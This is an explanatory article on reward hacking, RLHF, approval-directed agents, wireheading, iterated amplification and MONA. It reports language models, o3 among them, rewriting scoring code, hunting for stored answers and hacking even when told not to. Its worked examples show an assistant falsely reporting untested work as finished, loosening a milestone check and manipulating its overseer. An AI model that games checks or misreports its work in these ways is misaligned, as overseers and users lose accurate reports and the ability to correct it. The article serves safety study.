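# Training AI on human approval, and whether small errors in the reward can become catastrophic

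## Basic terms of reward, approval and error

Developers train many AI systems with *reward*, scoring what the system does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from measuring results, such as whether a program passes its tests. It can also come from an *overseer*, meaning the person, group or model whose judgement supplies the score. *Approval* is the overseer's rating of an action or plan, rather than a measurement of its results.

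Several proposals for safe AI call for a system that does what its overseer approves of. Proponents argue that such a system will fail mildly if its designers specify something slightly wrong. Critics argue that a very capable system will find any error in its training objective, enlarge it and make the damage irreversible. Both sides use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward.

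### Learning from reward

Suppose an AI assistant manages a ten-week software project. The *state* is its situation at a given moment, which includes the task list, the remaining budget and the messages in its inbox. An *action* is something it chooses to do, such as assigning a task or writing to the client. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. A *reward* is a single number that follows an action. Here, the company's dashboard awards points every Friday for milestones. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more points over the whole project, and an early action can receive credit for points that arrive late.

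How far ahead the total reaches depends on the *horizon*, the number of steps over which rewards count, and on the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once more for every step of delay. The discounted sum of rewards is the *return*. Training aims at the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with as many terms as the horizon has steps.

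E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose that in week one the assistant can either rush out a demo that earns 5 points that week or build a test system that earns 10 points in week six. With γ = 0.9, the later reward counts for 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 points, so the test system is worth more than the demo. Lowering γ to 0.8 cuts that to about 3.3 points, which makes the demo the better choice. With a horizon of three weeks, the test system is worth nothing because its reward comes too late to count. An agent with γ = 0 is *myopic*, meaning that its training counts only the reward of the current step.

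Reward changes the policy during training, but the choice of reward does not determine whether the finished system pursues reward or something else that happened to correlate with it.

### From human ratings to a trained model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply to an anxious client, so developers learn the reward from people. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers fine-tune a language model on example conversations until it answers questions instead of just continuing text. Next, they collect human judgements of its replies and fit a *reward model* to them. Finally, they train the language model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set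 the pattern, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

The human judgements are usually comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs one number r for a prompt and a reply, and the difference between two such numbers stands for the chance that a rater will choose one reply over the other:

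P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2 points higher than B, the model gives a probability of 0.88 that the rater will pick A. Fitting the model means minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picked A, the loss is 0.13. If the rater picked B, it is 2.13, and fitting pulls the two scores closer together or reverses their order. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect.

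RLHF is much simpler than the project assistant example. The whole reply usually counts as a single action, the episode ends there, and there is no discounting. The rater judges the reply before anyone has acted on it, so RLHF is an *approval-based design*, one in which approval selects, rewards or motivates an AI's actions. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs a test suite, and Lambert says this training takes a fast-growing share of computing power.

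A reward model is most trustworthy on text like the text its raters saw. Reinforcement learning, left alone, will move the language model away from such text wherever the score is higher. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, a policy that maximises the learned reward alone "may exploit reward-model errors". The usual remedy is a penalty on the distance between the trained model π and its starting point, the reference model π_ref. Training then maximises

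E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the replies y that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and large when the trained model often writes replies that the reference model would almost never write.

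Suppose the reference model sends a flattering status summary in one of every hundred replies and a plain one in the rest, and training would raise the flattering share to half. The divergence from the reference model would then be about 1.6. With β = 2, the penalty is 3.2 points, so the change increases the reward minus the penalty only if the flattering summary scores at least 6.6 points more than the plain one. With β = 0.2, a difference of about 0.7 points is enough.

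*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, uses the KL penalty partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applies the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model but doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. If the reference model already flatters clients half the time and raters like it, the penalty does little to stop the flattery from increasing. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned approximation.

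### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The *true reward* is a function that scores outcomes as the designers want them scored. Nobody has written it down. Training instead uses a *proxy reward*, which only approximates the true one. In RLHF, the two can differ because the overseer may misjudge a reply and because the reward model may mispredict the overseer's judgment.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a robot that cleans a three-room house. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the bedroom or kitchen, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two rooms, so the proxy's ranking is backwards. But a proxy that leaves out only the kitchen, giving 1 each for the attic and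 bedroom, never scores a worse set of rooms higher than a better one.

*Reward hacking* is getting high proxy reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Formal definitions compare the rewards that policies earn instead of relying on the designers' judgement. For Skalse and colleagues, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are any two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. This test is strict because a proxy can count as hackable even if both policies are excellent. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking then occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. This is closer to what people worry about in practice,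 but it excludes cases where a system falls well short of its best and still beats the base policy.

In the best-known early instance of reward hacking, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and ignored the course. That agent had no concept of a race. Such ignorance does not explain the behaviour of the language models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. On programming tasks, models changed the scoring code or found a stored copy of the answer. After OpenAI's model o3 made one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. In METR figures reproduced in Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), o3 set out to hack one task in 80% of runs, both with the original prompt and with one that asked it not to cheat. There were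 only 20 runs per prompt, but a strong effect from that request would have shown up.

METR qualifies the term, noting that a model earns no reward during an evaluation, so cheating there is evidence of something it learned earlier, when cheating was rewarded. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, supports this interpretation with newer models. Gui blocked every route by which the answer could leak, but nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's history and then across the file system, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui interprets this as a shortcut learned in training environments where answers leaked, not a sign of intelligence. Studies have found conflicting results on whether more capable models hack more often, but Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that their hacks have become more sophisticated.

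Reward hacking is a special case of *Goodhart's law*, which is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. A low acceptance rate is a fair sign that a university is sought after, but it becomes less reliable once the university starts to manage the rate.

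When a machine learning model is trained on a proxy reward, the proxy reward typically keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a time and then falls, sometimes abruptly. Lambert distinguishes this *over-optimisation* from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model also earns a high proxy reward on new examples, but the proxy is a flawed measure of the true reward.

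A quirk in a reward model can spread through this process without anything like a plan to cheat. Rogero retells OpenAI's account of a minor case, in which several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins unusually often. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to score replies that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures higher than similar replies without them. Training made the mentions more common, and OpenAI then used the output to fine-tune new models, which reinforced the habit.

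The case for much larger harm relies on *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that capable goal-directed systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Suppose the project assistant earns reward only for a finished product, over a long horizon. A bigger budget, administrator rights and staying switched on all make finishing more likely, so the assistant has a reason to seek them even if nobody lists them as goals. This reward is a *consequentialist objective*, one that scores only outcomes, not how the system achieves them. A short horizon weakens the incentive, since an assistant whose training counts only this Friday's points gains little from powers it could use next month. If the objective is flawed, the same resources and powers make the flaw harder for people to correct.

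### When the top rating selects the mistake

In the next example, an overseer rates the assistant's plans directly. The project is late, and the assistant has three options. The numbers are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

| Action | True value | Approval rating | Error in the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the client that the release will slip by two weeks | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Drop a minor feature and keep the date | 6 | 6 | 0 |
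| Report the untested payment module as finished | 1 | 8 | +7 |

An assistant that takes the top-rated action reports the module as finished, and the company gets a true value of 1 when it could have had 7. The overseer rated two of the three plans to within a point of their true value, but the assistant chose the third, which the overseer had badly overrated. This happened because a rule that picks the highest rating favours overrated plans as well as good ones.

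The danger depends on how many plans the assistant considers. Suppose one plan in a hundred is overrated as badly as the third, and that such a plan always gets the top rating. A random set of three plans contains at least one of them about 3% of the time, and a set of 300 contains one about 95% of the time. The overseer rates plans as well as before, but the *optimisation pressure* has increased. This term means how hard the system searches for high proxy reward, or how hard training pushes it towards that reward. The loss still stops at 6 points here, because every overrated plan is equally bad. It would grow further only if a wider search also found worse plans that still rate well.

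The approval-based designs proposed as safer alternatives use the overseer's rating in different ways. Paul Christiano's *approval-directed agent* takes the action its overseer would rate highest after reflection. *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains the AI on each step using only that step's reward, which includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. *Approval Reward* is Steven Byrnes's name for a human drive he hypothesises, and for its possible AI counterpart, that makes it rewarding to be thought well of or to imagine it. The error in the table's last row can occur in all three. Do these designs make such errors less harmful than a reward for results would? And does the harm from a small error keep growing as a system becomes more capable, up to *catastrophe*, meaning very large and irreversible harm such as the permanent loss of human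 control?

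## Agents that take the action a person would rate highest

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, proposed an agent that would choose its actions by predicting what a person would think of them. His essay survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, on a website for explaining technical subjects. It concerns Arthur, an AI, and Hugh, its human overseer. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

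a* = the action a with the highest E[R(a)].

R(a) is the rating, here from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give action a after careful thought. E averages over Arthur's uncertainty about that rating. Hugh doesn't need to look at the action, because Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would think.

Suppose Arthur manages the late software project from the previous section. An agent built to bring about outcomes Hugh likes would look for any steps that lead to a finished product, including ones Hugh would have forbidden had he known of them beforehand. An agent built to maximise the ratings Hugh actually enters could earn top marks with a false progress report, as long as Hugh believed it. Arthur takes the action Hugh would rate highest if he understood the situation and spent a few hours considering it. Hugh would presumably rate "report the untested payment module as finished" close to 0. RLHF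 is closer to maximising actual ratings, since its raters judge with whatever time and information they have.

Christiano considered several ways to get the forecast. The easiest assumes a system that can answer questions in ordinary language. For each possible action, the programmer asks it how Hugh would score the action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, then picks the action with the highest predicted score. No such system existed in 2014, but any large language model will now give an answer. A harder way is to learn R from examples of actions that Hugh has rated. Christiano was less comfortable with this method and would not have used it where the stakes were high, though it is the closest to current practice.

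### The weaker of two abilities

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions are. Suppose Arthur is playing chess and finds a queen sacrifice that wins in twenty moves. If Hugh would still call it a blunder after hours of study, Arthur plays something else. If Hugh is the better player, he would see the merit of the sacrifice, but Arthur might fail to predict that and play something else.

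Christiano gave several reasons to use Arthur even though Hugh could make decisions of that quality himself. Hugh can oversee many agents at once because the rating process is hypothetical and doesn't take up his actual time. He can also think for much longer than he could when making a real decision, with powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. And he can judge small steps instead of final choices. In chess, for example, he might rate each decision about which line of play to examine next. If Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second and Hugh considers each in depth, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

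The forum post *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* uses AlphaZero, a game-playing program, to illustrate the value of longer thought. It compares the move that AlphaZero's neural network proposes at once to a short-term preference, and the move that AlphaZero selects after searching through many continuations to a short-term preference "on reflection". Winning the game is a long-term preference. An approval-directed agent works from what its overseer, after long thought, would want done next.

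Christiano wanted the overseer and the agent to become more capable together. An agent of limited ability, Arthur, could advise its human overseer, Hugh, while he rates actions, or help him define a better overseer, which could then oversee a more capable Arthur. Arthur could also oversee its own successor. For this to work, the early overseers must approve of handing over to stronger ones and must recognise which changes are improvements.

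In a later essay, Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano wrote that users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems, though a person could take a few days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in a few seconds. Users could get help from other AI systems of the same kind, or delegate the evaluation to people they trust. He meant this arrangement to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was then.

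The later essay also says that these agents are robust partly because they have only as much foresight as the user. This is hard to reconcile with the plan to judge small steps, because a system made of a billion approved steps can make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. Christiano considered that an advantage, but it means Hugh no longer judges the decision itself, and his safety depends on the approved steps adding up to a whole he would approve of.

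### Rating a risky bridge

Arthur usually cannot tell exactly what Hugh would say, so the size of the ratings matters as well as their order. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99, because it is the best action if the bridge is sound. Staying has an expected rating of only 0.01, so Arthur drives across.

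Hugh ranked the two actions correctly whichever way the bridge turned out. His mistake was to punish needless caution as heavily as driving into the river. Suppose he instead rates staying at 0.995 when the bridge is sound:

| Action | Rating if the bridge is sound (99%) | Rating if it will collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Stay | 0.995 | 1 | 0.99505 |

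Arthur now stays. In these ratings, a collapse is 200 times as bad as a needless delay (a loss of 1 against 0.005), so Arthur crosses only when the odds of a collapse are below 1 in 200. If Hugh had rated staying at 0.98, Arthur would have crossed.

Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to rate the decision based on what Arthur knew at the time. Crossing without knowing the bridge is safe then gets a bad rating even if the bridge holds. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and why.

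The example shows that a dangerous mistake in approval can be hard to notice. Rating the best action 1 and all others 0 is a natural approach, and Christiano suggests it for simple environments. Here it makes the agent accept a 1% risk of disaster, but nothing appears to go wrong the other 99% of the time. An agent that crossed 100 such bridges would have a 63% chance of at least one collapse.

### The claim that errors stay mild

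Christiano nevertheless argued that approval-direction seems to "fail gracefully". If the specification is slightly wrong, the agent probably won't be actively malicious. In his example, the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and evaluates actions only superficially. The agent, Arthur, would then act half-heartedly rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. People would quickly notice the mistake, unless Hugh approved of actions that concealed it. By contrast, a system with a misspecified goal has a motive to hide the problem.

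He expected similarly mild results if Arthur reasoned wrongly about Hugh, or if the designers misspecified the whole rating process. If Arthur turned out smarter than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence would go to waste, and trial and error could fix that. If Hugh would approve, Arthur would also look for flaws in its own design and fix them, whereas an AI with the wrong goal might never correct that goal.

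How bad the result is with an apathetic overseer depends on the pattern of his errors. If carelessness makes Hugh's ratings nearly random, the case is favourable because Arthur has little to exploit. But careless people tend to favour whatever looks good at a glance, and if Hugh does, Arthur would pick plans like the false report on the payment module.

The *Act based agents* essay extends the claim to a wider family. Arbital lists approval-directed agents alongside imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer. Christiano calls them all *act-based* because they focus on what the user wants done in the short term. He pictures a landscape of possible interpretations of human preferences, with a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviour around the right one. Even the vaguest understanding of humans is enough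 to predict that a user would not approve of an action that kills them. Any interpretation near the right one leads the agent to ask the user what to do and not to manipulate them. He argues that all these starting points converge over time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the agent's learned model of the human could generalise badly. As Christiano summarises the objection in a comment on Arbital, the model might predict that humans approve of whatever maximises *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Such a model could fit the examples well, but it would need its own measure of value and its own way of working out what each choice would lead to. If these differed from the human versions, the action with the highest expected utility might kill the user, and the model would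 still predict that the user approves of it.

Christiano replied that this would be an objectively bad prediction of the human, and that it looks comically bad to a human. He thought the question was how hard it is to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain, and whether this seems easy only because we are humans predicting humans. Language models now provide some evidence for his view, since they are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and readily predict that people object to plans that would kill them. This evidence is weaker for plans unlike anything in that writing, where Yudkowsky's objection has more force.

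In the same comments, Ryan Carey pointed out that an agent that looks for the highest predicted approval, wherever it occurs, can reach extreme actions that nobody foresaw. He thought the outcome could easily be catastrophic. He accepted the claim for agents that sample from the things people ordinarily do, since actions close to good-enough ones may well be good too.

Suppose that one in a million of the actions a person might take in Arthur's position is a disaster, and that the model of Hugh wrongly gives it the top rating. An agent that copies a random human action picks the disaster one time in a million. Carey mentions a middle course called *quantilizing*, which means choosing at random from, say, the top-rated 1% of human actions. That group is a hundred times smaller and still contains the disaster, so the risk rises to one in 10,000. An agent that takes the top-rated of all the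 actions picks the disaster every time.

The model of Hugh is equally accurate in each case. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky therefore does not answer Carey, because a model can be right about nearly every action and still be wrong about the one a wide search selects.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to deal with such dangers. In another exchange on Arbital, about painting all cars pink, Christiano said that a user would weigh most of the problems on Yudkowsky's list along with how well a plan paints the cars. He wanted a human to reject plans with huge side effects, so that the agent would learn to avoid them. As Christiano understood him, Yudkowsky did not expect this to be easy to learn and thought researchers should solve the problems themselves.

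### Approving of the reasoning

Christiano's answer to agents that exploit errors in Hugh's ratings was to apply approval inside the agent as well. Predicting Hugh is difficult, and Arthur might do it in a goal-directed way, performing whatever calculation leads to a good prediction. Under *internal approval-direction*, Arthur instead performs a calculation because Hugh would rate the decision to perform it highly. For example, Arthur could search for plans that Hugh would overrate. Those plans might score very well, but Hugh would disapprove of the search, so Arthur would not start it.

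Arthur can't choose every internal step by forecasting Hugh's opinion of it. Making a forecast requires moving numbers around a processor, and forecasting Hugh's opinion of each move would require moving more numbers. Below some level, Arthur has to follow fixed instructions and rules of thumb, which its designers chose because they tend to produce approved behaviour. Above that level, it needs data about which steps people approve of, and Christiano admitted that there is far more data about which steps lead to which results.

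He thought approval could sometimes be easier to learn. He had recently written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of an optimisation. It used a simple rule, and the results were mediocre. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The program could then have used the model to choose a method and to decide when to ask him for more labels.

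Internal approval-direction moves the error in Hugh's judgement from his ratings of plans to his ratings of thoughts. This is an improvement if he can recognise an attempt to fool him more easily than a plan that would succeed in fooling him, which seems likely when the thoughts are in plain words. But neural networks do much of their work in numbers that people cannot yet read as they read words.

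Christiano's most important open question was whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed. In 2014 he also doubted that designers could find such an agent by searching blindly through candidates and testing only their behaviour, since an agent that maximises reported approval in tests may not do so elsewhere. He later decided that this kind of search could probably work. The change matters because developers now train their models in much this way.

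### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

An agent that learns from reward can sometimes get more of it by taking control of whatever delivers it. Researchers call this *wireheading*, by analogy with an animal that stimulates the pleasure centres of its own brain through a wire. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one.

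The easy problem arises when a program computes the reward and the agent tries to maximise whatever the program will output. The agent can then succeed by rewriting the program to output the maximum. The solution is for the agent to evaluate every plan, including plans to change the program, with the program as it is now. If the current program rewards finished software, it gives a low score to a future with a rewritten program and no software, so the agent leaves the program alone. Demski calls this an *observation-utility agent*. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, traces the idea through a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey to work by Nick Hay in 2005.

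The problem is harder when the agent has to satisfy a person. Nobody can write a program that contains everything Hugh wants, so a designer might tell the agent to maximise Hugh's evaluation of the results. The agent can then raise its score by deceiving Hugh or changing what he values. Approval-direction applies the earlier solution with Hugh in place of the program. Hugh judges each plan as he is now, before the agent has manipulated him. The following ratings are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

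| Plan | Rating by the present Hugh | Rating by a manipulated Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Hugh what he wants | 7 | 0 |
| Manipulate Hugh | 0 | 10 |

An agent that maximises the rating it will eventually receive manipulates Hugh, because he would then give it a 10. If it asked him instead, he would stay as he is and give it a 7. An agent that relies on the present Hugh's ratings asks, because he rates asking 7 and manipulating him 0.

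An implementation can easily lose this distinction. When Arthur learns from examples, it predicts the rating, if any, that Hugh will later enter. Christiano noted that this prediction depends on what Arthur expects itself to do. Suppose Arthur expects to manipulate Hugh with probability p. The expected rating is 10p for manipulating and 7(1 − p) for asking, so Arthur manipulates him if p is above 7/17, or about 41%. A strong enough expectation of misbehaving would be self-fulfilling. One fix is to define the rating as what Hugh would say if Arthur had not acted, so that the unmanipulated Hugh is the judge again.

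### A learned stand-in for the overseer

A real person cannot judge all these plans. Byrnes notes that someone going about his day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and that AI systems doing enough work to matter would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. Their plans would also be in terms that people cannot read. The agent therefore has to use a learned model of Hugh in his place, which leaves two difficulties that Demski had already identified.

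One problem is that the stand-in for Hugh can be wrong. The real Hugh might reject a subtle manipulation if he understood it, but the agent acts on the stand-in's rating. The solution to the hard problem is only as good as the stand-in's rating of the most misleading plan the agent considers, and over trillions of evaluations the agent will consider some very misleading plans. Fresh ratings from the real Hugh would expose some of the errors, as long as he sees the relevant plans before the agent does something irreversible. The general argument that small errors lead to catastrophe works only if he sees those plans too late.

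The stand-in may also be unable to understand the agent's plans. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Hugh does not currently know what that means, so an accurate model of him cannot interpret it either. If the stand-in rejects every plan it cannot follow, the agent loses much of its ability, and Demski doubts that it could then compete with systems that plan ahead freely. If the stand-in instead defers to the agent on such plans, Hugh's judgement no longer constrains them.

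### What became of iterated amplification

Christiano hoped to solve both difficulties by using the AI to strengthen its own overseer. His method, *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA), alternates between strengthening a human with AI help and training a model to match the strengthened human. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version based on imitation. The *amplified* overseer, written Amp(M), is a human who answers questions with access to the current model M. M learns to imitate Amp(M)'s answers, and the process repeats with the improved M.

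Suppose the question is whether the payment module is ready for release. The human divides it into ten smaller questions, asks M each one and combines the answers. Training then teaches M to give the combined answer on its own. In the next round the human again asks M ten questions, but each answer now takes the place of ten earlier ones, so a hundred simple answers support the final one. After six rounds, a million simple answers support it.

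With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process approaches a massive tree of humans who consult one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Approval-based amplification* instead trains M to give answers that Amp(M) rates highly. The amplified human then takes the place of the hypothetical Hugh who thinks at length with many assistants.

The method works only if people can break hard tasks into easier ones. Hubinger notes that the system will fail at any task that requires flashes of insight that trees of humans cannot reproduce. The safety of HCH also depends heavily on the people in it and how they behave. Training may also produce a model that only appears to imitate its target. To address this, Hubinger proposes that Amp(M) periodically inspect M with tools that show how it works inside. But M can become stronger than the targets it learned to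 imitate, and even an overseer stronger than M might miss the deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

Developers built their leading models with RLHF and verifiable rewards, not the full IDA procedure. Christiano had moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) by the time the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed him about his techniques. ARC now aims to describe the algorithms inside a model while it trains, so that developers could detect deception and reward hacking and train against them. The plan still needs a precise function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, though this function may be too slow to use in practice. Even with better tools for looking inside a model, someone would still have to decide what the overseer should approve of.

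Byrnes has always been sceptical of IDA, and expects systems built this way to be too weak to play an important part in causing or preventing a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. A commenter replied that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open mathematical problem, which suggested to him that the case against IDA would also rule out things AI has already done. But that model was trained in other ways, so its success is weak evidence about how capable amplification could make a system.

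Byrnes wants to keep approval-direction without IDA, and offers human pride as an example of how it might work in a mind. MONA, which co-author David Lindner explained on AXRP (2025), implements a form of approval-direction.

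## Rewarding each step by predicted approval instead of results

MONA brings approval-direction into reinforcement learning by training the AI on one step at a time, with the overseer's forecast as part of the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the method (*MONA*, 2025) for future systems whose strategies people may not understand well enough to evaluate. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. MONA is meant to prevent some reward hacking even when nobody notices it.

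The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an undesired strategy earns a high return over several steps. At least two of the steps are necessary for that return, and no single step is enough. *Single-step reward hacking* is an undesired action that gets a high reward by itself, such as a reply that flatters the client.

Suppose that in week one the project assistant can either write proper tests for the payment module or loosen the rule by which the dashboard counts a milestone as finished. Neither earns any points that week. In week two the assistant reports its progress. The dashboard awards 10 points if the assistant loosened the rule, but only 3 if it wrote proper tests, because they exposed bugs that it still has to fix. Loosening the rule and then reporting progress is a multi-step hack, because the assistant needs both steps to get the 10 points.

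### From total reward to approval of one step

In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

The part in square brackets lets points from week two count in favour of an action in week one. Myopic training drops it and keeps only r(sᵢ, aᵢ). MONA also drops it, but adds the overseer's forecast:

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

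Here r_I is the immediate reward that ordinary training would also give for this step. The *non-myopic approval*, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the table, the approval ratings are invented and γ is 1.

| Action in week one | Reward in week one | Reward in week two | Approval in week one | Ordinary total | Myopic total | MONA total |
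|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write proper tests | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Loosen the dashboard's rule | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

With ordinary training, the assistant learns to loosen the rule. Purely myopic training gives it no reason to prefer either action, so it learns neither the hack nor the useful preparation. With MONA, it learns to write the tests, because the overseer finds testing more useful than the change to the dashboard. This works even if she doesn't recognise that change as a hack.

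In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways a trained agent can acquire foresight. In ordinary training, foresight comes from optimising the sum of future rewards, which can produce strategies that nobody anticipated. Under MONA, it comes from the reward itself, because a person has already judged which actions will be valuable later. The agent can still act faster than a person, or propose a new strategy and explain why it would work.

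How well a MONA agent performs therefore depends on the forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn after the step, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the total reward. This is reassuring about capability but not safety, because if the reward is flawed, the optimal policy includes the hacks. With a perfect forecast of the dashboard's points, the assistant would go back to loosening the rule.

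The MONA paper also considers rewarding each step by a forecast of what a particular expert would earn by taking over afterward. A MONA agent then does at least as well as the expert from every state. Unlike a perfect imitator, it can also outperform the expert by choosing a better step than the expert would have, as long as the forecast for that step is higher.

### What the agent has a reason to control

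Farquhar and colleagues' main theoretical claim is about incentives. They draw each training method as a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from actions to the states and rewards they affect. An agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if it could get a higher score by setting that variable directly. This incentive exists exactly when arrows lead from the action, through the variable, to a reward the agent is optimising.

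Under Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper, a MONA agent taking action aᵢ has a control incentive on the state that the action produces, the immediate reward and the approval. It has none on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all of them.

The proof traces the causal arrows from an action to the next state, through later states, to a later reward. Ordinary training counts that reward, so the agent has an incentive to control every state along the path. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't count and has no arrow leading to anything that does, so the path creates no such incentive.

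MONA still rewards the agent for the overseer's approval of the current step, so the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now. Suppose the assistant describes the looser rule as routine maintenance, and this raises the overseer's approval from 1 to 6. MONA would then train the assistant to loosen the rule and describe it that way.

The theorem also describes the training objective, not the policy that training produces. Farquhar and colleagues don't guarantee that a MONA agent will avoid multi-step hacks, even with perfect optimisation. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step happens to earn high approval, and then be in a position to complete the hack. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that considers one step earns 91, while an agent that considers two earns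 −91. They still expect hacks found by accident to be much less dangerous than hacks that training searches for.

Leaving single-step hacks in place is progress only if they are easier to deal with than multi-step ones. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues assume that a single action is easier to evaluate than a long plan, because it offers fewer opportunities to tamper with sensors or rewards and cannot lead far into situations that no person has seen. Designers can also choose steps small enough to limit the harm each one does, and a short horizon weakens the agent's incentive to seek resources and power. Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step hacking to produce useless behaviour more often than dangerous behaviour.

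In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah, a co-author, gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant. An inattentive overseer might approve of a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked on "Book". The overseer would then see the wrong page and approve of going back. Shah expected the agent to be inefficient and sometimes click the wrong link, but not to be useless. His example makes Christiano's claim that failure would be mild more specific, and it relies on the mistake being visible and reversible at the next step.

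### Experiments with tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments built to make multi-step hacking likely and easy to observe. Two of the environments had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model. Both methods received the same feedback in each comparison, but only ordinary training let the reward from the second step influence what the model learned to do in the first.

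In the programming environment, the model read a problem in ordinary language and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another copy of Gemini rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but it was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The model then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. This simulates a developer who has to rely on an AI to help define success. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

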